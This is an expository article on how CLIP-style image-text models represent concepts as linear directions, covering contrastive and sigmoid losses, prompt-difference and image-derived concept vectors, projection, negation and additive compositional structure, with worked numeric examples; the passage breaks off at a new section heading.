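# Linear concept directions in CLIP-style image-text embedding spaces

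## How CLIP-style models place images and text in one space

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a type of neural network that turns each image or piece of text into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers called its embedding. It gives an image and a fitting caption similar embeddings. OpenAI released the first CLIP model in 2021, and a family of later models uses the same design. Because images and text share one vector space, arithmetic on text embeddings can carry over to images.

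Subtracting the embedding of "a photo of a person" from the embedding of "a photo of a smiling person" should leave a vector related to smiling. A user can sort portraits by the dot product of this vector with each portrait's embedding (the sum of the products of matching entries). They can also add a multiple of the vector to one portrait's embedding, which should give a point near the embeddings of similar people who are smiling. An image search can then find that point's neighbours, or an image generator can turn it into a picture.

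A concept direction is a vector along which embeddings should vary as one concept varies. The smile vector is a text-derived direction, because it comes from prompts alone. An image-derived direction comes from the embeddings of photographs that people labelled for the concept.

Sorting portraits by whether the person is smiling only requires smiling portraits to score higher than unsmiling ones more often than not. Shifting an image embedding along a text direction requires more. When a person starts to smile, the image embedding has to move in nearly the same direction as the text embedding does when the word "smiling" is added, and this has to hold for old and young faces, indoors and out. In *StyleCLIP*, an early statement of this assumption, Patashnik, Wu and colleagues (2021) expected text and image directions for the same change to be roughly collinear, at least in well-trained regions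 of the space. They used differences such as "a sports car" minus "a car" to steer an image generator. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) applied the same idea to "a face with Eyeglasses" minus "a face". These edits can also change related attributes. In *StyleCLIP*'s "grey hair" edit, only the hair changed when there was a strict limit on which of the generator's controls could move, but with a looser limit, wrinkles and the shape of the face changed too. The prompt mentions only hair, but grey hair and age go together in photographs.

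Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, sorted face photographs by age and compared the result with the true order using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and around 0 for a random one. On the Adience dataset, a single prompt scored 0.670, the difference between two prompts scored 0.782, and a direction fitted to labelled images scored 0.917. Words therefore recover much of the ordering, but not all of it. Subtracting one prompt from another does not always help. On one set of crowd photographs, the difference scored 0.315 and the single prompt scored 0.523.

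### Two encoders and a contrastive loss

A CLIP-style model contains an image encoder and a text encoder, which share no weights. Their internal feature vectors may differ in length, so each encoder ends in a projection layer, a learned matrix that maps its features to a common number of dimensions. In ViT-L/14, a widely used version of the original CLIP, that number is 768. The model compares images with texts in the resulting vector space, called the joint space.

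The model then divides every embedding by its own length, which puts all of them on a sphere of radius 1. For an image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $y$ of unit length, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them:

$$x\cdot y=\cos\theta .$$

This cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Adding a concept direction to an image embedding generally changes its length, so users usually rescale the result to length 1.

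The encoders learn from captioned images; the original paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), used 400 million pairs. In each training step the model embeds a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions and computes all $N^2$ cosines. The training objective, called symmetric InfoNCE, treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the batch's captions as answers, and each caption as a question with the images as answers:

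$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right].$$

Each fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The numerator draws matched pairs together and the denominator pushes mismatched ones apart. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a small difference in cosine counts. It is itself a learned quantity, which in CLIP starts at 0.07 and, as Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, note, settles at 0.01. (Many papers write the multiplier $1/\tau$ instead, and some of them call that the temperature.)

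Two pairs are enough to see the loss at work. Suppose the cosines are these:

| | Caption "a dog" | Caption "a car" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Photo of the car | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The loss consists of four comparisons, two along the rows and two down the columns. Each comparison has two candidates, and the probability of the right one is $1/(1+e^{-g/\tau})$, where $g$ is its cosine similarity minus that of the wrong one.

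| Comparison | Lead | Probability at τ = 0.07 | Probability at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo to its caption | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Car photo to its caption | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| Dog caption to its photo | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.9997 |
| Car caption to its photo | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

Averaging the negative logarithms gives a loss of 0.44 at a temperature of 0.07 and 0.09 at 0.01. The car caption, which fits the dog photo almost as well as its own, accounts for about 36% of the loss at 0.07 and 86% at 0.01. Lowering the temperature therefore concentrates training on the mismatched pairs whose similarity is closest to that of the correct pairs.

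The loss depends only on how much higher the cosines of matched pairs are than those of mismatched pairs. Adding 0.5 to every cosine in a batch would leave it unchanged, so it doesn't require a matched image and caption to have the same embedding. In practice, image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the joint space, a separation known as the modality gap.

How much, then, does training guarantee about directions? Let $x'$ and $x$ be photographs of a person smiling and not smiling, and let $t'$ and $t$ be the embeddings of their captions. If the model matches both photographs correctly, then $x'\cdot t'>x'\cdot t$ and $x\cdot t>x\cdot t'$. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

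$$(x'-x)\cdot(t'-t)>0 .$$

Correct matching therefore guarantees only that the angle between the image change and the text change is less than 90 degrees. An angle of 80 degrees would satisfy the inequality, but the part of the image change perpendicular to the text change would then be 98% as long as the whole image change. Shifting needs nearly parallel directions, which must have another source, such as regularities in the data. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) gives one such explanation for hierarchies. A caption for a picture of a dog may say "dog", "mammal" or "animal", and training pulls each of these text embeddings towards the average embedding of the images below it in the hierarchy, so the text embeddings take on the arrangement of the image embeddings.

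### SigLIP's sigmoid loss

Many newer models use a different objective. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, introduced SigLIP, which replaces the multiple-choice question with a separate yes-or-no question for every image-caption pair in the batch:

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}} .$$

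Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a matched pair and −1 for any other, $t$ is a learned multiplier that replaces $1/\tau$, and $b$ is a learned bias. Training starts with $t=10$ and $b=-10$. The dog photo and its caption, with a cosine of 0.30, would then score $3-10=-7$, a match probability of about one in a thousand. Starting with low probabilities makes sense because nearly all pairs in a large batch are mismatches. Without the bias, the early steps of training would go into correcting for this imbalance.

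Each term in this loss can be computed without the rest of the batch, which saves memory. Zhai and colleagues found that the loss clearly outperformed the softmax version at batch sizes below about 16,000 and that its advantage shrank as batches grew.

The two losses also require different geometry. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025) proved in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* that the sigmoid loss can reach zero only if one cut-off separates the cosines of all matched pairs from those of all mismatched pairs. The image-to-text half of InfoNCE needs only a separate cut-off for each image. If both of the car photo's cosines in the example fell by 0.10, to 0.12 and 0.18, this half of InfoNCE would not change. But the matched car pair, at 0.18, would then be below the mismatched pair at 0.27, so no single cut-off could separate all matched pairs from all mismatched ones.

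SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sigmoid loss and adds others, including one for generating captions and one for predicting hidden parts of an image. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, a SigLIP 2 model roughly the size of CLIP's ViT-L/14 classifies 82.5% of images correctly without training on the test's labelled images, compared with 75.5% for CLIP. The largest SigLIP 2 model reaches 85.0%. SigLIP 2 encoders are now common in larger systems, and *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) notes their use in the Gemma and Qwen models. They also take the top places in the comparison by *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), where OpenAI's ViT-L/14 ranks no higher than 25th. Findings about concept directions in the 2021 CLIP may therefore not hold for the encoders now in use.

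### Classification already uses prompt differences

To classify images with no labelled examples, a user writes one prompt per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and embeds the prompts as $w_1,\dots,w_K$. The model scores class $k$ as $x\cdot w_k/\tau$ and chooses the class with the highest score. This zero-shot classifier is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. The original CLIP paper describes it as a logistic regression without a bias. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) likewise treats the prompt embeddings as the rows of a linear readout.

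For two classes A and B, the margin between the scores is

$$\frac{x\cdot w_A}{\tau}-\frac{x\cdot w_B}{\tau}=\frac{x\cdot(w_A-w_B)}{\tau}.$$

So the decision depends on the image only through its dot product with the difference between the two text embeddings. Anything the two text embeddings have in common cancels. If a portrait has a cosine of 0.26 with "a photo of a smiling person" and 0.24 with "a photo of a frowning person", then at a temperature of 0.01 the margin is 2 and the model gives smiling a probability of 88%. SigLIP behaves the same way. *BiCLIP* (2026) writes SigLIP's usual zero-shot rule as a softmax over scores that all contain the same bias $b$, which cancels in the margin.

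Anyone who has classified images with CLIP has therefore used text-derived directions, even without computing them. Some recent papers compute them explicitly. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) turns 168 pairs of opposites, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail", into unit vectors and scores images by their dot products with them. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) does much the same with adjectives and their antonyms, and states that the method assumes directions in text and images are roughly parallel. Good zero-shot accuracy is evidence that these directions sort images well. It is much weaker evidence that they can be used to shift image embeddings, because classification doesn't test where an embedding lands after a vector is added to it.

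### Projection, probes and AUROC

Deleting a concept takes one more operation. Let $u$ be a concept direction scaled to length 1. The number $x\cdot u$ measures how far $x$ extends along $u$, and orthogonal projection subtracts that part:

$$x_{\perp}=x-(x\cdot u)\,u .$$

The result is perpendicular to $u$, so every projected image scores zero on that direction. Some attributes need more than one direction. The sums of multiples of several vectors form a subspace, which is a line for one vector and a plane for two that do not point along the same line. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, then $x_\perp=x-UU^{\top}x$ removes the part of $x$ that lies in it.

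Projecting out $u$ removes all of an embedding's component along $u$, but it may not remove all of the change that smiling causes. Suppose that prompts give $u=(1,0)$, while real smiles move image embeddings by $(0.8,0.6)$. The directions agree well, with a cosine of 0.8, but after projection, smiling and unsmiling portraits still differ by $(0,0.6)$. In general, a cosine of $c$ leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of the change's length, which is 60% here and 31% when $c$ is 0.95.

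A probe, a small classifier trained on frozen embeddings with labels, can detect such remainders by testing whether a property can be read from the embeddings. A linear probe has the same form as a zero-shot classifier, a weighted sum and a threshold, but it gets its weights from labelled examples instead of prompts. The original CLIP paper favours linear probes over retraining the whole network, because retraining can compensate for flaws in the embedding and so hide them. A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network, can also pick up curved boundaries and combinations of features. How much this helps depends on the property. Averaged over seven encoders, three of them CLIP models, Sonthalia and colleagues got a rank correlation of 0.861 for age on Adience with a linear fit and 0.878 with a nonlinear one. For the left-right turn of a head, the figures were 0.434 and 0.597. A property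 that a linear probe misses may therefore still be present in the embedding.

Researchers often evaluate a probe or direction by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two smiling portraits score 0.9 and 0.4 and two unsmiling ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The smiling portrait scores higher in three of the four smiling-unsmiling pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even for a classifier with a badly placed threshold.

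### Three questions about concept directions

The age results suggest that a text-derived direction transfers in part to images, at least for sorting. The inequality above shows why success at matching captions does not settle whether a direction transfers.

SpLiCE is a method for describing an image embedding as a weighted sum of directions, each named by a word. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026), a later paper, shows the weighted word lists it produces. For a picture of fruit, the list starts with "fruits", with a weight of 0.170, followed by "fruit", "vitamin" and "platter". For a street scene, "slum" and "marketplace" have almost the same weight, and the list also includes "africa". Such a list may reflect what the picture contains or what web captions tend to associate with similar pictures.

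The same paper removes a component associated with cats from an embedding and feeds the result to an image generator, and the cat disappears from the picture. A probe might still detect the cat in the edited embedding, so deleting a direction may not fully delete the attribute. This hardly matters for editing pictures, but it matters a great deal when someone projects gender or race out of a classifier to make it fairer.

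## Building a concept direction from contrasting prompts

The embedding of the prompt "a photo of a smiling person" reflects the photograph and the person as well as the smile. Building a concept direction from text mostly means removing the content unrelated to the concept. Four common constructions differ in how much of that content they remove.

### Four constructions from text

The simplest construction removes nothing. It uses the embedding of one prompt as it stands, as a zero-shot classifier does for each class. The next subtracts the embedding of a contrasting prompt, giving $t^+-t^-$. A user can also average this difference over many matched pairs that differ only in the concept, such as "a blurry photo of a smiling woman" and "a blurry photo of a frowning woman". If $d_i=t_i^+-t_i^-$ is the difference for the $i$-th of $n$ pairs, the averaged direction is

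$$\bar d=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i .$$

The last construction computes the leading principal component of the same differences, which is the unit vector $u$ that maximizes $\sum_i(d_i\cdot u)^2$.

A toy space with two coordinates shows what subtraction achieves. Let the first coordinate hold whatever all portrait prompts have in common and the second hold the smile. Suppose the smiling prompt is $(3,1)$ and the frowning prompt is $(3,-1)$. Their cosine is 0.8, although they describe opposite expressions. The difference is $(0,2)$, so the shared content has gone. Now score two portraits:

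| Portrait | Coordinates | Score with the smiling prompt | Score with the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmiling close-up | (0.9, −0.2) | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| Smiling person in a cluttered room | (0.5, 0.4) | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The single prompt ranks the unsmiling close-up first because it looks more like a typical portrait, while the difference between the two prompts ranks the pictures correctly. If both pictures had the same first coordinate, the single prompt would also have ranked them correctly, so subtraction matters most when the images vary a lot in the content the prompts share.

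Wang, Chan and Loy (2022), in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, scored photo quality with a two-class zero-shot classifier whose prompts were "Good photo." and "Bad photo." This amounts to ranking photos along the difference between the two prompt embeddings. "Good photo." alone agreed poorly with human ratings, and adding the antonym helped greatly. The researchers attributed this to ambiguity: "a rich image" may be full of detail or may show wealth, and an antonym helps to settle which is meant. Their final version, which also drops the image encoder's position information, reached a rank correlation of 0.695 with human ratings on the KonIQ-10k dataset. Tuning only the two prompts on rated photos, with the network fixed, raised the correlation to 0.895. The text encoder could therefore produce a much better direction for photo quality than "good" minus "bad", but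 finding it required labelled images.

Averaging the differences over several pairs reduces the effect of incidental wording. Suppose three pairs give differences of $(2,0.6)$, $(2,-0.2)$ and $(2,0.2)$, where the first coordinate represents the smile and the second represents youth. Their mean is $(2,0.2)$. The youth content that varied from pair to pair has largely cancelled, but the youth content common to all the pairs remains, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not remove it.

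The leading principal component of these three differences is almost parallel to their mean, but its sign is arbitrary, so it may point towards frowning. Standard software also subtracts the mean before computing components, which here leaves $(0,0.4)$, $(0,-0.4)$ and $(0,0)$. The leading component of those captures only youth. To avoid this, the user has to skip the centring or include each difference a second time with its sign reversed. Principal component analysis also gives further components, which are useful when one direction is not enough.

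### Directions from labelled images

Researchers built concept directions from images before CLIP existed. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) in 2018. To compute a CAV, a researcher passes images that show a concept and images that do not through a network, then trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal features for the two sets. The CAV is the classifier's weight vector. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) also defines a relative version, in which the second set shows another concept instead of a random mixture. This version is the closest image counterpart to subtracting one prompt from another.

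A simpler image-derived direction is the difference of class means, $\mu_+-\mu_-$, the average embedding with the concept minus the average without it. The "pattern" vector generalises this. For embeddings $a$ and concept labels $t$ it is

$$h=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a,t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)},$$

which describes how much each coordinate of the embedding changes, on average, per unit of the label. With yes-or-no labels it points the same way as the difference of means. It also works for graded labels such as age.

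All of these depend on the comparison set. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hide and Seek* that replacing the "not a cat" images changes the cat vector, even though the network stays the same. A prompt difference has the same weakness, since "dog" minus "cat" and "dog" minus "car" are different directions.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

The classifier's weights often point in a different direction from the difference of means, because the direction that best detects a concept need not be the one along which embeddings move when the concept changes.

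Suppose a smile adds 1 to the first coordinate of an embedding, and lighting of strength $b$ adds $b$ to both coordinates.

| Portrait | Embedding | Score on (1, 0) | Score on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsmiling, dim | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Smiling, dim | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Unsmiling, bright | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The change direction is $(1,0)$ by construction, but it is a poor detector because the bright unsmiling portrait scores highest on it. The direction $(1,-1)$ detects smiles perfectly because the lighting cancels. It is a poor direction for editing, however, because adding it to the first portrait gives $(3,1)$, which in this space represents a person with twice the smile and half the light.

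More generally, let both groups scatter around their means with covariance $\Sigma$. The direction with the largest gap between the means relative to the spread is

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-),$$

which matches the change direction when the scatter is equal in all directions. Otherwise the factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ tilts the detector away from directions in which embeddings vary for unrelated reasons. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) gives this as a reason to prefer the covariance vector when correcting a biased network.

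Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured the discrepancy on images where they knew the true change. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened hand X-rays, and swapped the parts of computer-drawn birds, so they had each picture with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the pattern vector had a higher cosine similarity with the true change than the classifier's weights did. The classifier's weights were better at separating the two groups, as the formula predicts. The networks they tested were image classifiers rather than CLIP models, but the argument applies to any embedding.

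A user builds a prompt difference by changing the concept in the text, then uses it to detect the concept in images. Contrastive training also adjusts the text embeddings for detection, so a prompt difference that sorts portraits well may resemble $(1,-1)$ more than $(1,0)$.

### Vision models that have no text encoder

Many vision models never see a caption, so they offer nothing to compare a prompt with. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a linear map is often enough to connect such a model to CLIP. They ran ImageNet's training images through both models and fitted a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ by least squares, so that $W^{\top}f(x)+b$ approximates the CLIP embedding of image $x$, where $f(x)$ is the vision model's feature vector. For a text embedding $t$, averaged over several templates,

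$$(W^{\top}f(x)+b)\cdot t=f(x)\cdot(Wt)+b\cdot t .$$

The last term is the same for every image, so $Wt$ is a concept direction in the vision model's own feature space, apart from the length scaling in the cosine. The same fit can be reused for any number of later concepts.

The results were good for models trained only on ImageNet. Self-supervised ones, which learn without class labels, sorted images into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. Most of the models recognised colours better than the CLIP model that supplied the text embeddings, but most were barely above chance at reading digits, which CLIP also struggled with.

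The researchers also scored 28 attributes in RIVAL10, an image dataset with ten classes of animals and objects, using the features of a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The average AUROC was 0.8. A linear classifier trained on those 28 scores identified the class correctly 93.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for one given the true attribute labels. The scores are much less accurate than the labels, so the classifier probably came this close partly by using other information about the class that the scores contain.

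Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, mapped in the opposite direction, from CLIP into the vision model, in order to explain its predictions. A vision model has no text features to fit against, so images alone would have to determine the map. The researchers therefore trained a second map back to CLIP and penalised any text embedding that did not return to its starting point after the round trip. For a concept vector $v_c$ in the vision model's space, they computed how fast the score of class $k$ rises as the features move along it:

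$$S_{c,k}=\nabla\Phi_k\cdot v_c .$$

At the last layer before the output, the gradient $\nabla\Phi_k$ is the class's weight vector, so testing a concept takes one dot product and no images. But this test treats $v_c$ as the direction in which an embedding moves when the concept changes, which is a stronger assumption than ranking requires.

In their main test, the researchers planted a bias in a set of chest X-rays labelled for several conditions. They removed every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. A network trained on the remaining images could then recognise atelectasis by detecting devices. The researchers ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by $S_{c,k}$ and read the top 50 for atelectasis. By their own labelling, 44 of these concerned devices in the biased network, compared with 13 in a network trained on the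 full data. The method therefore detected the planted bias. The 13 could reflect a real dependence on devices in the ordinary network or errors in the map.

*LG-CAV* (language-guided CAV) doesn't use a map between CLIP's space and the vision model's space. For each concept, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) recorded CLIP's cosine similarity between the concept's description and each of 1,000 unlabelled images. They then trained a vector in the vision model's space to reproduce those similarities. They tested the method on 468 visual concepts, with ten positive and ten negative training images for each. They measured how accurately it distinguished images with the concept from an equal number without it, so chance is 50%.

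| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CAV | 68.9% | 71.3% | 65.4% |
| Text-To-Concept | 70.0% | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| LG-CAV, raw cosines | 67.2% | 67.5% | 63.2% |
| LG-CAV, rescaled cosines | 74.9% | 74.2% | 69.0% |
| LG-CAV, all components | 77.5% | 76.5% | 70.5% |

Copying CLIP's raw cosines made the vectors worse than ordinary CAVs. Cosines in the two models have different averages and spreads, and most of the gain came from rescaling one set to match the other. The table measures only detection, and it does not show how well language alone would work, because all three LG-CAV versions also trained on the twenty labelled images.

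Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) still use these methods in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They average the embeddings of several captions per concept, apply mean-centring, and use linear maps to connect CLIP to two older classifiers. They then search for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes a prediction. For some correctly classified images of ships, keeping only the concept "harbour" preserved the prediction.

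Tokas and colleagues use the text vector only to find images of a concept and the patches where the concept appears. They then hide those patches and measure how the classifier's output changes. With a ResNet-18 trained on celebrity faces, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.615 with reference values, compared with 0.319 for the original CAV method. The reference values also came from hiding parts of images, which may favour their approach.

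### Negation

"A street with no cars" is a poor contrast for "a street with cars". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) tested CLIP-style models on multiple-choice questions about images. When the right answer was a negated sentence, the models often did much worse than chance because they tended to ignore words such as "no". The training data partly explains this. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7% of captions contain a negation, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that the negated captions often do not fit their images.

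Although image search makes little use of negation, the text encoder does represent its presence. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) had a language model negate 4,000 captions and trained a linear classifier to tell the originals from the negated versions. At the text encoder's fourth layer, the classifier was right at least 99% of the time in all three CLIP models they tried.

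They then pushed the encoder's internal state $h$ towards the classifier's unit weight vector $w$ at every layer,

$$h\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,w,\qquad \alpha=0.13 .$$

On 900 short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", the share of top results that satisfied the whole query rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, as judged by a large vision-language model. A CLIP model fine-tuned on 12 million negation examples scored 53.1%. With a smaller judge, the fine-tuned model scored higher, 55.9% to 53.7%. On a second test with only ten queries, all for unusual scenes, the top result was right for eight queries instead of six.

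The push happens inside the text encoder, so later layers can still combine the negation with the noun. Adding a fixed vector $n$ to the finished query embedding would instead add $x\cdot n$ to the score of each image $x$, whatever the query negates. Each image's score would change by the same amount for "no cars" as for "no dogs", so a single negation vector in the joint space cannot serve as a concept direction.

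Some methods rely on negation anyway. *PromptMagician* (2023), a system for refining image-generation prompts, forms an opposite with "not" when the user cannot name one. For ImageNet, Huang and colleagues described each class as "a photo of class k, not k'", where k' is the class it is most often confused with. If CLIP ignores the "not", the description resembles both classes. Moayeri and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving negation out of the prompt. To find skis without snow, they keep images that score high for "skis" and discard those that score high for "snow".

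### Concepts with no opposite

Some concepts, such as "dog", have no natural opposite to subtract, the way "smiling" has "frowning". Subtracting "cat" gives a direction for telling dogs from cats, which may be of little use for telling dogs from bicycles. One remedy is to subtract an average over many words. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), which studies the internal layers of models that process both images and text, subtracts the mean over 100 unrelated words, such as "gondola" and "knowledge". This removes what words have in common without having to choose a specific concept to subtract, and it avoids accidental differences in wording between hand-written pairs of prompts.

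Another remedy is to contrast a prompt with the same prompt minus the concept. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for broad concepts such as sexual content, which it argues are too varied for a single direction. It rewrites each prompt without the concept, generates images from both versions, and takes the differences between the images' CLIP embeddings. It then clusters these differences and keeps one direction per cluster.

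Neither work compares its baseline with the alternatives on the same concepts, so choosing a baseline is still largely a matter of judgement. Subtracting a poorly chosen baseline can give worse results than subtracting none, as it did when Sonthalia and colleagues ranked crowd photographs.

### Correlates and wording

Tokas and colleagues note that the vectors for "baldness" and "male" can be similar, since most bald people in photographs are men. They tried to separate such concepts with Löwdin orthogonalisation, which replaces a set of vectors with mutually perpendicular ones that stay as close as possible to the originals. On the celebrity faces, with mean-centring, this raised the correlation with their reference values from 0.526 to 0.615 for SigLIP but lowered it from 0.371 to 0.237 for CLIP. The procedure removes all overlap, including overlap that reflects a real relation between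 the concepts, which may be why it sometimes lowers the correlation.

The problem also appears in the reverse task of finding words for an image-derived direction. In *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*, Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to name directions representing ten known classes. Most of the names fit, but the top-ranked name for the frog direction was "mating", and "frog" ranked fifth.

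Measurements of sensitivity to wording disagree widely. Wang and colleagues changed only the template or the adjectives in their quality prompts:

| Prompt pair | Rank correlation on KonIQ-10k |
|---|---|
| "Good photo." / "Bad photo." | 0.695 |
| "High definition photo." / "Low definition photo." | 0.592 |
| "High quality photo." / "Low quality photo." | 0.537 |
| "There is good in the photo." / "There is bad in the photo." | 0.214 |
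| "A photo of good." / "A photo of bad." | 0.116 |

Tokas and colleagues, by contrast, got between 0.605 and 0.634 on the celebrity faces with three templates, and 0.615 when they averaged the templates. Their templates ("a photo of", "a photo showing", "an image of") mean nearly the same thing and all produce grammatical phrases, unlike "a photo of good". They also needed only the 50 best matches for each concept, while Wang and colleagues had to rank every photo. Bad grammar cannot be the only cause, because "high quality" is grammatical and still did much worse than "good".

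## When the embedding of a combination is the sum of its parts

A colour direction computed from "a red car" and "a blue car" will also work for shirts only if changing "red" to "blue" moves both embeddings in much the same way. The two changes match exactly when every embedding is a sum, with one part for the colour and one for the object:

$$t_{a,o}=m+p_a+q_o .$$

Here $t_{a,o}$ is the embedding of a prompt with attribute $a$ and object $o$, $m$ is the mean over all the prompts, and $p_a$ and $q_o$ are vectors for the attribute and the object. Subtracting the red car embedding from the blue car embedding cancels $m$ and $q_{\text{car}}$ and leaves $p_{\text{blue}}-p_{\text{red}}$. The difference is the same for the shirts, so the four embeddings are the corners of a parallelogram.

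### Ideal words and interaction terms

Real embeddings fit this model only approximately. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, showed that simple averages give the best fit. Adding a vector to every colour and subtracting it from every object would leave all the sums unchanged, so they require the colour vectors to sum to zero, and the object vectors too. Setting the derivative of the squared error with respect to $p_a$ to zero gives $\sum_o(t_{a,o}-m-p_a-q_o)=0$. The $q_o$ cancel, and with $n$ objects

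$$p_a=\frac1n\sum_o t_{a,o}-m .$$

The vector for red is therefore the average embedding of all the "red" prompts minus the overall mean. Trager and colleagues call such vectors ideal words. The ideal word for red differs from the embedding of the word "red" and depends on which other colours are in the list. The difference between the ideal words for blue and red is the averaged prompt difference from the previous section, with one pair of prompts per object.

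Suppose four prompts have these embeddings:

| Prompt | Embedding | Additive fit | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | (7, 9) | (7, 8) | (0, 1) |
| Blue car | (3, 7) | (3, 8) | (0, −1) |
| Red shirt | (7, 1) | (7, 2) | (0, −1) |
| Blue shirt | (3, 3) | (3, 2) | (0, 1) |

The mean is $(5,5)$, the colour vectors are $(2,0)$ for red and $(-2,0)$ for blue, and the object vectors are $(0,3)$ for car and $(0,-3)$ for shirt. The last column holds the interaction term, which depends on the combination of colour and object. For the red car it is

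$$e=\tfrac14\,(t_{\text{red car}}-t_{\text{blue car}}-t_{\text{red shirt}}+t_{\text{blue shirt}}),$$

and it is zero exactly when the four points form a parallelogram.

Changing the color from red to blue moves the car embedding by $(-4,-2)$ and the shirt embedding by $(-4,2)$. The cosine between these changes is only 0.6, although the additive fit explains 93% of the variance in the embeddings ($R^2=0.93$). Most of that variance is the difference between cars and shirts, which the fit captures perfectly. An additive fit can therefore have a high $R^2$ even when the direction for an attribute differs between objects.

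With three factors, such as colour, object and background, there is an interaction term for each pair and one for all three together. Trager, Achille and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions*, linked these terms to probabilities. CLIP's probability for a caption is proportional to $e^{x\cdot t/\tau}$, so a sum in the caption embedding becomes a product in the probability. If the embeddings are additive, colour and object are therefore independent given the image. The converse also holds if the image embeddings span the whole space.

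Colour and object are not independent given a blurry photo that could show a lemon or a lime, because learning that the fruit is yellow makes a lemon more likely. An embedding can also be partly additive. If colour and object are independent once the background is known, their pair term and the three-way term vanish, but colour and object may each still interact with the background.

### How well the model fits text

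The 2023 paper tested ideal words on MIT-States and the shoe collection UT Zappos, two sets of photographs labelled with attribute-object pairs. For MIT-States, ordinary zero-shot classification needs 28,175 text embeddings, one for each pair's caption, while ideal words need 360. The table shows how often CLIP ViT-L/14 got both the attribute and the object right.

| Text vectors | MIT-States | UT Zappos |
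|---|---|---|
| One per full caption | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| Separate prompts for attribute and object | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| Ideal words | 11.5% | 10.8% |

Dropping the interaction terms improved classification on MIT-States but somewhat reduced accuracy on the shoe images. Neither result is strong evidence about whether the prompt differences are parallel, because Trager and colleagues proved that ideal words give the same answer as full captions under a much weaker condition than exact additivity. The most likely attribute for an image must not depend on the object, and the most likely object must not depend on the attribute.

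A retrieval experiment relied more directly on the differences. The task was to find photos of a particular garment in a described setting, given five example photos of the garment. Each query was the embedding of a sentence such as "A person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch", minus the average embedding of shirt photos, plus the average embedding of the examples. The mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the correct photo's rank) was 37.0%, compared with 17.6% for the sentence alone and 22.1% without the subtraction. The method assumes that replacing a generic shirt with this one changes the embedding in about the same way in every setting.

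### Image embeddings

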